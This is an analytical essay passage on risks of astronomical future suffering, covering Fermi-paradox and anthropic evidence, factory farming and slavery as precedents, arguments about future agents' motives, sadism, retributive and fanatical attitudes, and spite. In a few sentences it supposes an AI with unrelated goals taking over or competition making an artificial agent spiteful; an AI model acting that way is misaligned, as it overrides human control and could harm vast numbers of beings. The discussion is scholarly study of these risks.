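Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue for this second explanation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the share of planets with life and the share of those that develop intelligence. In one of the paper's examples, nine factors of 0.1 each give a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look practically impossible. But if each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the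 galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

Sandberg and colleagues start with a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, based on their estimates of the uncertainties. The lack of visible civilizations raises this to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they include. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38% to between 39% and 85%.

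For s-risks, it matters more which factors change. Including an earlier survey of 100,000 galaxies lowers the paper's median estimate for the share of habitable planets with life from 0.64 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, but lowers the median lifetime of a detectable civilization only from 1 million to 900,000 years. The empty sky is thus strong evidence that civilizations are rare but weak evidence about what a civilization does once it exists. This conclusion would change if biologists knew much more about the origin of life, or if the share of civilizations that become detectable were as uncertain as the share of planets with life.

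Astronomers might also miss civilizations that do expand. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes models in which ambitious civilizations spread across many galaxies but are typically about a billion light years away. At least half the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are less than 300 million light years away. A civilization that set out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light would take about 1.1 billion years to get here, and the light from its departure would take a billion, so we could see it coming only during the last tenth of its journey. After it arrived, there might be no independent civilization left here to observe it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes this selection effect as a possible reason why we see no frontier of expansion, and adds that quiet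 civilizations could spread without using energy on a galactic scale.

Infrared surveys also don't measure suffering. A galaxy full of happy minds would give off the same heat as one full of miserable minds, and a survey of galaxies would miss a civilization that powered its simulations with the light of a single star.

Natural s-risks are even harder to rule out, because animals on another planet emit no detectable waste heat. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of sustaining life, and that the lack of visible civilizations does not mean that nothing on them can suffer. If a thousand planets had histories like Earth's, the universe would already contain a thousand times Earth's suffering, and an s-risk would have happened without anyone here observing it. This is more plausible if life is common and intelligence is rare than if life itself almost never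 starts. In the model by Sandberg and colleagues, it is more likely that life almost never starts, partly because they treat the origin of life as far more uncertain than the step from life to intelligence.

### Do catastrophes with survivors leave better evidence?

Our survival is usually considered weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Every observer finds a past without one, even in a very dangerous universe. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. An s-risk would leave observers, because its victims have to be alive to suffer. This suggests that the absence of s-risks from our past is stronger evidence that they are rare than our survival is that extinction is rare.

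The argument works only if the absence of any observed extinction is misleading, which Thomas (2024) denies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One example in the debate is a planet with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in every period, where life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Life rarely survives many eruptions, so survivors usually have an unusually quiet past. In the histories where life survives, eruptions occur in only about 1 period in 11, while the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

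Thomas accepts this calculation but says it leaves out half the evidence. On such a planet, life would have only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of lasting 20 periods. The fact that life has lasted so long is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are less frequent than that. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. He imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies Earth's geological record. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, while people on Earth could not, but both have practically the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same conclusion.

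If Thomas is right, the absence of past cases counts fully as evidence about both extinction and s-risks. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, it is better evidence about s-risks than about extinction. But this difference doesn't help much, because most s-risks have not yet had a chance to happen, so surviving witnesses would have had nothing to report. The difference also disappears when the victims are out of sight, as they would be in a distant galaxy, or when the civilization that causes the suffering takes over every place from which someone else might have observed it.

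### Precedents on Earth

With so little direct evidence, arguments about s-risks rely on smaller cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks would be new only in scale, because the mechanisms behind them are familiar. Tyrants and terrorists have caused vast harm on purpose. Factory farming and much of the brutality of war came more from convenience and indifference than from malice. In nature, animals have always suffered from hunger, disease and predation. The Center thinks that with new technology and population growth, the same mechanisms could harm far more beings.

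Slavery is the clearest historical example of suffering as a by-product of production. DiGiovanni argues that, apart from punishments, slaveholders mostly did not aim to cause suffering. They wanted labour and gave the people who did it little or no moral consideration. A future civilization might treat digital workers the same way if it were hard to build minds that work well without suffering.

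Factory farming is the largest human-caused example still going on. According to DiGiovanni, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat each year since 1970, and the number had reached 70 billion a year by 2020. The human population roughly doubled over those fifty years, so population growth alone cannot explain the increase. In an introduction to s-risks for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann draws the general lesson that technological capacity combined with moral indifference can lead to a moral catastrophe.

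Wild animals show that suffering can occur without industry or intention. Their suffering is also the simplest kind to scale up, because that would take only more planets with wildlife. DiGiovanni expects that if people or their successors spread wildlife through space and left it alone, each planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

### From the mechanism to the scale

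These precedents are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but it is harder to say whether they are evidence that suffering could reach the scale of an s-risk. A thousand times today's factory farming would mean 70 trillion animals a year, far more than Earth could feed. Even if the number had grown sevenfold since 1970, and that growth somehow continued, it would take nearly two centuries to reach 70 trillion. An s-risk of this kind therefore requires something with no precedent, such as large settlements in space or cheap artificial minds that can suffer, and we can't estimate how likely those are from the history of farming.

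Supporters can reply that an s-risk doesn't require the mechanism to become more common. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of a huge population could still be astronomical in scale. If the future contained 10²⁰ sentient beings and one in a million of them lived as badly as a battery hen, that would be 10¹⁴ beings, more than a thousand times the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020. If civilization becomes that large, avoiding an s-risk would require the mechanism to disappear almost completely, which it has never come close to doing on Earth.

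But a civilization able to grow so large may also have less use for the practices that cause suffering. DiGiovanni cites long-term improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and the gradual extension of moral concern to more beings. Cultivated meat could end the demand for farmed animals. Digital minds might be cheaper and more productive than biological ones, and their designers could make them happy. If these trends continue, those practices might fade before anyone has the power to scale them up.

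However, human welfare improved during the same decades in which the number of farmed animals soared. Technology benefited those who controlled it and those whose interests they took seriously, but some of its harms fell on other beings. So the choice of reference class matters for the victims too. The trend in human welfare is a reason for optimism if future digital minds have a status like that of today's citizens, but if their status is closer to that of chickens, the relevant trend is the growth in meat production. DiGiovanni uses the improvement in human welfare to support a focus on the worst cases, because if ordinary suffering is likely to decline anyway, a larger share of the remaining suffering comes from futures in which that progress fails.

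So far, the precedents do little to separate two hypotheses. The first is that civilizations expand any practice that is useful to them, whoever suffers from it. The second is that they abandon cruel practices once they have an affordable alternative. Both predict factory farming while meat from animals is cheaper than any good substitute. A substitute that was just as cheap and just as good would help test them. If the number of farmed animals then fell quickly, that would count against the first hypothesis. If people kept farming animals on the same scale, that would count against the second.

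## Why would most agents aim at something other than suffering?

The other general reason to expect s-risks to be rare concerns what agents want, rather than the historical record. People often pursue good things for their own sake, such as a friend's happiness, but rarely pursue suffering for its own sake. We call this claim the incentive asymmetry. If it also holds for future agents, even those with far more power than anyone has today should hardly ever use that power to cause suffering.

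### What future agents will want

The most detailed version comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They ask whether a future in which humanity or its successors settle space would be good or bad overall. Future agents will have powerful tools, so the answer depends largely on their preferences, especially those about things that don't affect them personally. These other-regarding preferences, such as kindness, hatred and a taste for beautiful landscapes, matter most to beings without the power to protect themselves.

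Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' preferences with the ones we would have after long and careful reflection. The preferences are parallel to ours if the agents value what we would value, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would disvalue, and orthogonal if they care about things we would be indifferent to.

Future agents will probably be more intelligent than we are, know more and have more time to think. If they try to work out what is right, they should therefore tend towards the conclusions we would reach in the same position. If they don't try, perhaps because human values have drifted or because an AI with unrelated goals has taken over, their preferences could be almost anything. Since the space of possible preferences is vast, theirs are much more likely to be orthogonal to ours than exactly opposite. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips has no particular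 aversion to flourishing life.

Present-day humans offer some support for this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people would, all else equal, prefer all humans and animals to be happy, and that fewer have a general preference for suffering. Societies also ban hurting some others but don't ban helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to make some powerless group suffer and 95% were opposed, laws would probably keep the share who did so below 5%. But if the 95% were indifferent, as many people are towards farmed chickens, there might be no such laws.

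Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate this asymmetry in a calculation they label "wild guesses". They assume that future agents will, in expectation, spend 40 times as many resources on preferences parallel to ours as on anti-parallel ones, so about 2.5% of the combined total goes into creating new disvalue. They also assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would want to help, and that in this case a quarter of the resources spent on parallel preferences would go towards reducing existing disvalue. The expected share spent on reducing disvalue is therefore 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5% of the total. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about preventing bad things would expect future agents to prevent about twice as much disvalue as they create.

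In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni thinks the evidence could justify a ratio of at most 10 to 1, because the agents who spread most successfully will probably want more life, including life that suffers. At that ratio, the disvalue created rises to 10% of R and the disvalue prevented falls to 4.5%. The two are equal at about 20 to 1, and nobody has data that could distinguish a ratio of 10 to 1 from one of 40 to 1.

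Even a ratio of 40 to 1 wouldn't make deliberate suffering negligible. It could mean that agents in every future spend a fortieth of R on causing it, or that agents in one future in forty spend all of R on causing it. R may be a small part of a civilization's resources, since Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that most of them may go to purposes we would find neutral. But a small part of a galaxy's resources would still be enough for an s-risk.

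### The best and the worst possible worlds

The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by comparing extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Good outcomes are easy to explain because people want them, for themselves or for others, and use resources to get them. Terrible outcomes are mostly side effects or means to some other end. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) quotes MacAskill's suggestion that even sadistic acts may have served partly to maintain power and signal status.

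MacAskill asks how likely the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, is compared with the worst, anti-eutopia. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says eutopia might come about if humanity deals with the great risks, deliberates for a long time, and then tries to create the best world it can. In the corresponding story for anti-eutopia, everyone gets together and decides to make things as bad as possible. He finds that very hard to believe, and asks how many people in history have been "effective anti-altruists". He calls the evidence about the value of the future "pretty weak" but considers this argument very powerful.

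However, MacAskill also holds that the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good, because the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. So it isn't enough for eutopia to be likelier. Let the best world have value 1 and probability p, and let the worst have value −k and probability r. Together they contribute

p − kr

to the expected value of the future, which is positive only if p/r is greater than k. The best world has to be likelier by a larger factor than the factor by which the worst is more extreme. If eutopia has a 5% chance and anti-eutopia is ten times as bad as eutopia is good, the chance of anti-eutopia must be below 0.5%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the chance must be below 1 in 20,000. MacAskill judges that the difference in likelihood is the bigger consideration, but the argument from motives doesn't supply a number to compare with k.

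The comparison matters even less for someone concerned with expected suffering. A best world without suffering adds nothing to the sum and can't offset the suffering in other worlds. Whether eutopia has a 5% or a 50% chance, anti-eutopia contributes its probability, r, times the suffering in it. So if MacAskill's argument succeeds, it shows that the future is worth having on a view that lets happiness make up for suffering. It supports the claim that s-risks are negligible only to the extent that it shows r is tiny in absolute terms.

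### Choosing a goal at random

The vastness of preference space is in itself a reason to expect most agents to aim at something other than suffering. If intelligence and goals vary independently, a very capable agent could have almost any goal. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, and only a tiny fraction call for as much of it as possible. Nobody is trying to give future agents goals of that kind.

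A toy model shows how strong this effect can be. It represents a goal as a direction in n-dimensional space, given by the weights the goal puts on n independent features of the world, one of which is the amount of suffering. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. If we pick a goal's direction at random, its cosine with the direction of "more suffering" averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The cosine exceeds 0.5 for one goal in four when there are three features, but for only about one in 20 million when there are a hundred.

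But in this model, an agent with a random goal is just as unlikely to strongly favour reducing suffering as increasing it. The size of the space of possible goals is therefore a reason to expect indifference, but not benevolence. The optimistic part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument has to rest on a different claim, that future agents will inherit humane values or arrive at them by reflection.

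Nearly orthogonal goals can also be dangerous in this model. With a hundred features, the weight on suffering is typically about 8% of the largest possible weight, and is as likely to be positive as negative. An agent that could move the world equally far in any direction, and went as far as it could towards its goal, would then typically change the amount of suffering by about 8% of the most it could. With a million features, the figure is still about 0.08%, which would be an enormous change if the agent controlled a galaxy. Real agents may give suffering a weight of exactly zero, which never happens in the model, but they may still cause it while pursuing something else.

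The weakest assumption is that goals are random. Evolution, upbringing, training and competition all favour some goals over others, and counting the possible goals doesn't tell us how often these processes produce each one. Human goals are often about what other beings feel, and people may want someone they hate to suffer. Anyone trying to give an AI humane goals would also be aiming for ones that give welfare great weight, and a near miss could be worse than a random goal. If simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, "as much suffering as possible" is more likely than most others, although "as much happiness as possible" is just as simple.

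### From rare aims to rare outcomes

Even if almost no agent aims at suffering, it doesn't follow that astronomical suffering is improbable. There are two routes to it, so

P(s-risk) = P(aim) × P(s-risk | aim) + P(no aim) × P(s-risk | no aim).

The incentive asymmetry implies that P(aim) is small, which limits only the first term. Suppose agents who want suffering gain control in one future out of a million and always succeed, and the other futures each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in an s-risk. The probability of an s-risk is then about one in a thousand, and 99.9% of it comes from futures in which nobody wanted the suffering, so making malevolent agents a hundred times rarer would hardly change the total.

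The first term could still matter for expected suffering, because agents who want suffering could produce it far more efficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, only a fraction of this supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of those experiences are intense. They think minds designed for extreme experiences might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing them. If the deliberate catastrophe in the example were a thousand times as large as the unintended one, the two would contribute equally to expected suffering.

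Agents whose preferences merely differ from ours can also act in ways we would strongly oppose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of conservationists, who want to preserve ecosystems and have no wish for wild animals to suffer, but who will often oppose what someone concerned about that suffering would recommend. DiGiovanni extends this point to space. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. The expected increase in wild animal suffering is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1 Earth's worth, and the people responsible might be motivated only by a love of nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz might agree about where the danger lies, since they find it plausible that most expected future disvalue comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents.

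Persson and Savulescu grant the asymmetry in motives but reply that it is much easier to harm than to benefit. Almost anyone with a car could kill or injure many people by driving into a crowd, but nobody can save that many alone on an ordinary day. Organisms and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can make the whole fail. Technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no device that does comparable good. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they are likely to harm others for smaller benefits to their own side. Accidents, too, are more likely to make things worse than better.

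This is a good reason to doubt that the future will go well, but a weaker reason to expect s-risks. Most of these examples involve breaking something, and broken things often stop working. A war that kills everybody causes terrible suffering for a while, but then human suffering ends. Suffering on an astronomical scale requires vast numbers of beings to stay alive, or constantly replace one another, in bad conditions. Factory farms and wild populations meet that requirement because farmers have a reason to keep breeding animals and wild animals reproduce on their own.

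### Between the extremes

Comparing only the best and worst worlds also leaves out nearly all the others. Persson and Savulescu object that even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, the most probable future could be a bad one slightly less extreme than anti-eutopia.

Suppose that eutopia is worth 100 and has a 10% chance, while anti-eutopia is worth −1,000 and has a 0.1% chance. Together they contribute 10 − 1 = 9 to the expected value of the future. But if the remaining 89.9% of futures have an average value of −10, they contribute about −9, which cancels almost all of that gain. These futures are on average only a tenth as bad as eutopia is good, yet they account for about nine times as much expected disvalue as anti-eutopia.

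MacAskill thinks middling futures have close to zero value. He says in the interview that in an enormous number of possible futures we lose almost all of our potential, and that these might be a little good or a little bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect fairly bad futures to be less bad, on net, than fairly good futures are good, because few agents in the bad ones would use resources to produce disvalue efficiently.

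An argument that most futures are mediocre doesn't rule out s-risks being common, because "close to zero" is relative to the best that a civilization could do with a galaxy or more. A future with the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example, but without the 10³⁵ happy ones, would be an s-risk. But if each unhappy life was as bad as a happy one is good, this future would be only a ten-billionth as far from zero as one with just the happy beings.

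How much suffering these middling futures contain depends largely on who lives in them. MacAskill distinguishes agents, who can plan and change their circumstances, from patients, who are conscious but can't. Agents want their lives to go well and can act to improve them. MacAskill thinks it unlikely that the distant future will contain very large numbers of patients. If he is right, almost everyone would protect themselves from suffering out of self-interest.

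Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the possibility that powerful agents might create digital minds as tools, for work, experiments or entertainment. Minds that matter morally could be among these tools, and they could outnumber the agents many times over. Their welfare would depend on whether the agents cared about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly optimistic, because even a little concern might be enough to avoid most suffering without losing much productivity. MacAskill observes that AI models are currently property, and that by default digital beings would stay property even if they became sentient. The incentive asymmetry is least reassuring for these beings, because their owners could treat them badly without wanting to harm them.

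DiGiovanni adds that disvalue may be simpler to produce than value. Many people who think about the long-term future believe that a really good world needs a combination of things, perhaps including freedom, variety, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure, and that much of the value is lost if any of them is missing. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good but surely isn't very good, while a world containing only intense physical pain is very bad.

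The difference can be large. If a great future had to meet ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, it would have only an 11% chance of meeting them all, while suffering would count in full whether or not they were met. If this is right, it weakens Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case, because resources spent on creating value would achieve less than they suppose. But this depends on a theory of value, and there is no such difference if pleasure is good in the same simple way that pain is bad. The difference also affects the balance between good and bad much more than the amount of suffering, which doesn't depend on how hard it is to create value.

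### If nobody chooses

Every version of the incentive argument depends on agents' aims determining what happens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that this might not hold. Today, economic and political structures often produce results that don't match individuals' preferences, and they give extra weight to the interests of the powerful. Competition could have a stronger effect in future. If the groups that grow fastest are the ones that abandon every concern except growth, they will eventually control most resources, even if nobody thinks this is a good outcome.

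Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer several replies, including Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours patience over selfishness. An agent who wants to do good in the distant future has the same reason as a selfish one to survive and gather resources now. Carl Shulman adds that in a race to settle space, altruists would be at only a slight disadvantage against agents who care only about expansion. Agents could also stop the competition by forming a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level.

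These replies show that altruism could survive competition, but not that it would prevail. Tomasik, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, notes that humane values have only mild control over the present, and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. DiGiovanni points out that a paperclip maximizer is patient too, and that a superintelligent sadist could be. Once a singleton exists, competition no longer shapes its values, so the outcome depends on whatever values it has.

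Selection doesn't favour suffering as such, and a competitive process might eliminate conscious minds if they turned out to be inefficient. But evolution, the one long-running example of undirected selection, did produce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. A single deadly injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single piece of good luck could increase it. Animals also try to shorten painful events and prolong pleasant ones, so pain has to be stronger to teach them as much in less time. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that designed digital minds wouldn't be subject to these pressures. This is a reason for hope if someone designs the minds with their welfare in view, but a much weaker one if the minds compete, copy themselves and change with little supervision.

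### Fewer people aiming at the good

MacAskill has since revised his view of what future people will aim at, in two Forethought essays written with Moorhouse. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value available. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that most people probably wouldn't steer towards that range.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish people who want particular things that happen to be good from people who want whatever is best and are ready to change their minds about what that is. They think the second attitude is uncommon. People today mostly want more of what they like, including their own power. Superintelligent advisers might not change this, because many people would ask them how to get what they already want, just as politicians choose advisers who share their worldview.

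Great wealth would not necessarily make people altruistic either. The usual argument for expecting altruism is that people run out of selfish uses for money and spend the rest on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that someone could go on wanting more galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines to their own image. They estimate that billionaires' combined wealth of about $16 trillion would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that billionaires give only about 6% of that, roughly $50 billion, to philanthropy.

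MacAskill nevertheless raised his estimate of the future's expected value. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it could be, given that humanity survives. He later moved close to 10% and then settled on 5–10%. The main reason for optimism in the new essay is trade. A minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, which might cost very little in a rich civilization. The main danger is that an agent could extort concessions from that minority by threatening to harm the beings it cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that on many moral views, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

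We can infer little about suffering from the percentages. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essays model the future's value as a product of factors between zero and one. That product can never be negative, although it's easy to imagine futures with negative value. *Convergence and Compromise* does discuss such futures elsewhere, as a possible result of threats.

For s-risks, the revision weakens only one part of the incentive argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fewer agents to want the good for its own sake, and those are the agents who would notice that some unfamiliar kind of mind was suffering and use resources to stop it. But they give no reason to think that more agents will want suffering for its own sake. They also mention that self-interested people might create digital servants with bad lives if they benefited from doing so, and that designers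 could make digital minds that never complain. If the best and worst futures are both narrow targets, and few people aim at the best and almost nobody at the worst, most of the probability lies with the futures in between. The amount of suffering in those futures depends on what resources it would take to avoid and whether anyone with power is willing to use them.

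## Which agents might want others to suffer?

The incentive asymmetry holds for most agents, but there are exceptions. Some people enjoy cruelty, and many more think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Competition could make an artificial agent spiteful, and a programming mistake could turn a humane goal into its opposite. How much a motive matters depends not just on how common it is, but also on whether the agents who have it tend to gain power and whether it lasts until someone can act on it on a large scale.

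### Sadism and related traits

Psychologists call four traits the Dark Tetrad: sadism (taking pleasure in other people's pain), psychopathy (lacking empathy and guilt), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), and narcissism (having an inflated sense of one's own importance). *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people malevolent if they have at least some of these traits to a very high degree.

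Only sadism involves wanting suffering for its own sake. Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism matter because they weaken the restraints on cruelty and tend to occur together with sadism and with each other. Paulhus and Williams (2002) found correlations of 0.25 to 0.50 among these three traits. Althaus and Baumann take this kind of overlap as a sign of a general factor of malevolence, similar to the general factor of intelligence. But at a correlation of 0.25, one trait accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another, so many people who score high on one have ordinary scores on the other.

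Estimates of how common these traits are depend heavily on the measure. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the long-term risks from such people, cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples with 11,497 adults that puts psychopathy at about 4.5% of the general population (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The figure is 1.2% with a standard clinical checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. The essay also reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they wanted certain people to suffer, even if it meant joining them in hell, and about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

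The 17% probably overstates how many people are sadists. Someone who agreed may have been thinking of an abusive parent or a war criminal and wanted revenge. The figure may also be too low in one respect, because people have more reason to hide a wish for others to suffer in a survey than to invent one.

### Gaining power and keeping it

Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are more likely than others to rise to power. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave fame and control, and a willingness to betray friends helps in a ruthless contest. The meta-analysis fits this suspicion, with a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples of managers, executives and some other professionals, nearly three times the general rate. Althaus and Baumann also point to dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler repeatedly watched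 a film of the executions of people who had plotted to kill him.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Power can also make people crueller, and violent upheavals put anyone who hesitates to murder at a disadvantage. The conditions that led to the atrocities may therefore have partly shaped the dictator's character.

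Institutions and rivals stop many malevolent people. *Reimagining malevolence* notes that highly violent people tend to end up in prison or dead, which limits their influence. Psychopathy also tends to go with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, which hinder anyone trying to win and hold high office. Democracy and the separation of powers make it harder for one person to take control, and Althaus and Baumann think many of the most promising political safeguards may already exist. But these checks work best against people who can't control themselves. A patient and charming sadist has no reason to see a therapist, may never commit a crime, and can lie on a personality questionnaire.

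So far, death has ended the rule of every tyrant who escaped these checks. Stalin's successor Khrushchev broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced AI and mind uploading (copying a person's brain onto a computer) could let a dictator rule forever, with nobody left to restrain any sadistic tendencies.

It is less clear whether the ruler's cruelty would last as long. *What is malevolence?* cites evidence that even people with strong dark traits rate those traits as unlikeable on average, so some might choose to become kinder if they could change themselves. But *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering for its own sake, in which case their cruelty doesn't rest on a factual mistake that more knowledge would correct.

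Suppose that 1% of people would use unlimited power for cruelty, and that they are three times as likely as others to obtain it. If one person ever gained permanent control of the world, there would be about a 3% chance that that person would use it for cruelty. On these numbers, sadistic rule on a cosmic scale is very improbable only if one person is unlikely to gain permanent control.

### The wish to punish

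Retribution is a more widespread motive than sadism because people can regard it as justice. Retributivists hold that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, even if it doesn't deter crime or reform criminals. Sadism violates nearly every moral code, but strong moral convictions may lead someone to want retribution. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly feel that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, while a preference for suffering in general is rare. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12% of respondents said they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong.

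Most people want punishment only for a small number of serious offenders, and they don't want it to be extreme or permanent. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes an original survey that tested how many people would drop these limits. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency.

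One statement in the survey said that if no hell existed, people should create one where evildoers suffer extremely and endlessly. The researchers counted only respondents who agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. More than half of all respondents said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, which today would mean over 80 million people.

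These answers are poor evidence of what anyone would do. Many online participants hurry through surveys to earn more per hour, and some may have agreed just to express disapproval of evil. The samples also did not represent whole populations. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the initial checks. Of those, 51% agreed that people should create a hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. A stricter selection of 748 participants across the six countries gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

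The essay suggests that acting on a stated wish for others to suffer could become easier. Someone with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to say what should happen.

Agreement with the statement about hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, so differences in sadism explain little of the support for eternal punishment. Agreement also correlated with several signs of ideological fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. DiGiovanni adds that retributive attitudes appear throughout history and may therefore persist unless people argue against them.

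### When an ideology removes the limits

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain of their doctrine, hate an enemy group, and accept any means of defeating it. As a result, they may regard everyone who disagrees with them as a wrongdoer and think that no punishment is too severe. The paper estimates that there are between 500 million and 1 billion fanatics, or 6–12% of the world's population. This estimate is very rough because it relies mainly on surveys of support for violence and depends on where one draws the line between fanaticism and other strong convictions.

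Fanatics have often gained power. The essay names fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 174 million deaths, 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period, to fanatical actors. A commenter objects that ideology often just accompanies conquests that would have happened anyway, and points out that the religiously tolerant early Mongol Empire killed on a vast scale. The reply is that some atrocities, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge, plausibly would not have happened without fanaticism.

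Even if that is right, death tolls are an imperfect guide to s-risks, which depend on victims staying alive. Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison are closer precedents because torture there seems to have gone beyond what deterrence or interrogation required.

The essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical authoritarian states today. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies have roughly 75% of output. Dogmatism also leads to bad decisions, and hatred of outsiders makes alliances difficult. Nazi Germany, for example, drove out Jewish scientists, many of whom then helped its enemies.

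On the other hand, fanatics are more willing to attempt a coup and to die for their cause. They also may not need to win completely. According to the essay, they could still cause astronomical suffering if they permanently held 1% of the reachable universe, and other powers might be unable or unwilling to stop them.

The most totalitarian regimes have also proved hard to remove from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell only when foreign armies defeated them. Advanced surveillance could make internal resistance even harder. Careful reflection, in which Brauner and Grosse-Holz place their hopes, might not change fanatics' minds, because a fanatic may regard doubt as betrayal and want to become more devout rather than better informed.

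Building a hell is still a large step beyond fanaticism. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have recommended it, and most believers would probably find the idea blasphemous. The danger would come from a misreading of religious doctrine, or from a secular movement that treated political enemies the same way. We have no good estimate of how likely either is.

According to the essay, deliberate harm will probably become more important as technology advances, because more will then depend on what powerful agents want and less on nature. Deaths from starvation and infectious diseases, for example, have fallen dramatically since 1800. But greater control over nature can also increase the suffering that people cause as a side effect, as it has with factory farming.

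### When harming a rival pays

Spite means harming someone else at a cost to oneself. Biologists have studied it in species ranging from insects to bacteria. In the survey of 37,000 people, about 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two.

Selection can favour spite when success depends on doing better than others. Suppose two programs have 10 points each, and their designers will copy whichever scores higher. If one program gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, it wins by 9 to 7, although both have lost points. This works less well in a larger group, because the other rivals also benefit from the victim's loss without giving up any points. With N competitors, destroying 3 points of one rival lowers the rivals' average score by 3/(N − 1), which exceeds the 1 point given up only if N is less than 4.

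Spite can even increase an agent's own payoff if others respond to it by backing down. DiGiovanni cites work on this kind of selection by Possajennikov (2000) and by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007). A simple example has two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce amounts x and y, the price is 12 − x − y. A firm that cares only about its own profit chooses x to maximize

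x(12 − x − y), which gives x = (12 − y)/2.

Two such firms produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. Now suppose the first firm dislikes its rival's profit as much as it likes its own. It maximizes the difference between the two profits,

(x − y)(12 − x − y), which gives x = 6 whatever the rival does.

A rival that knows this and cares only about profit cuts its output to 3. The price is then 3, so the spiteful firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9.

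| Dispositions | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is spiteful | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One firm is fully spiteful, and its rival knows | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
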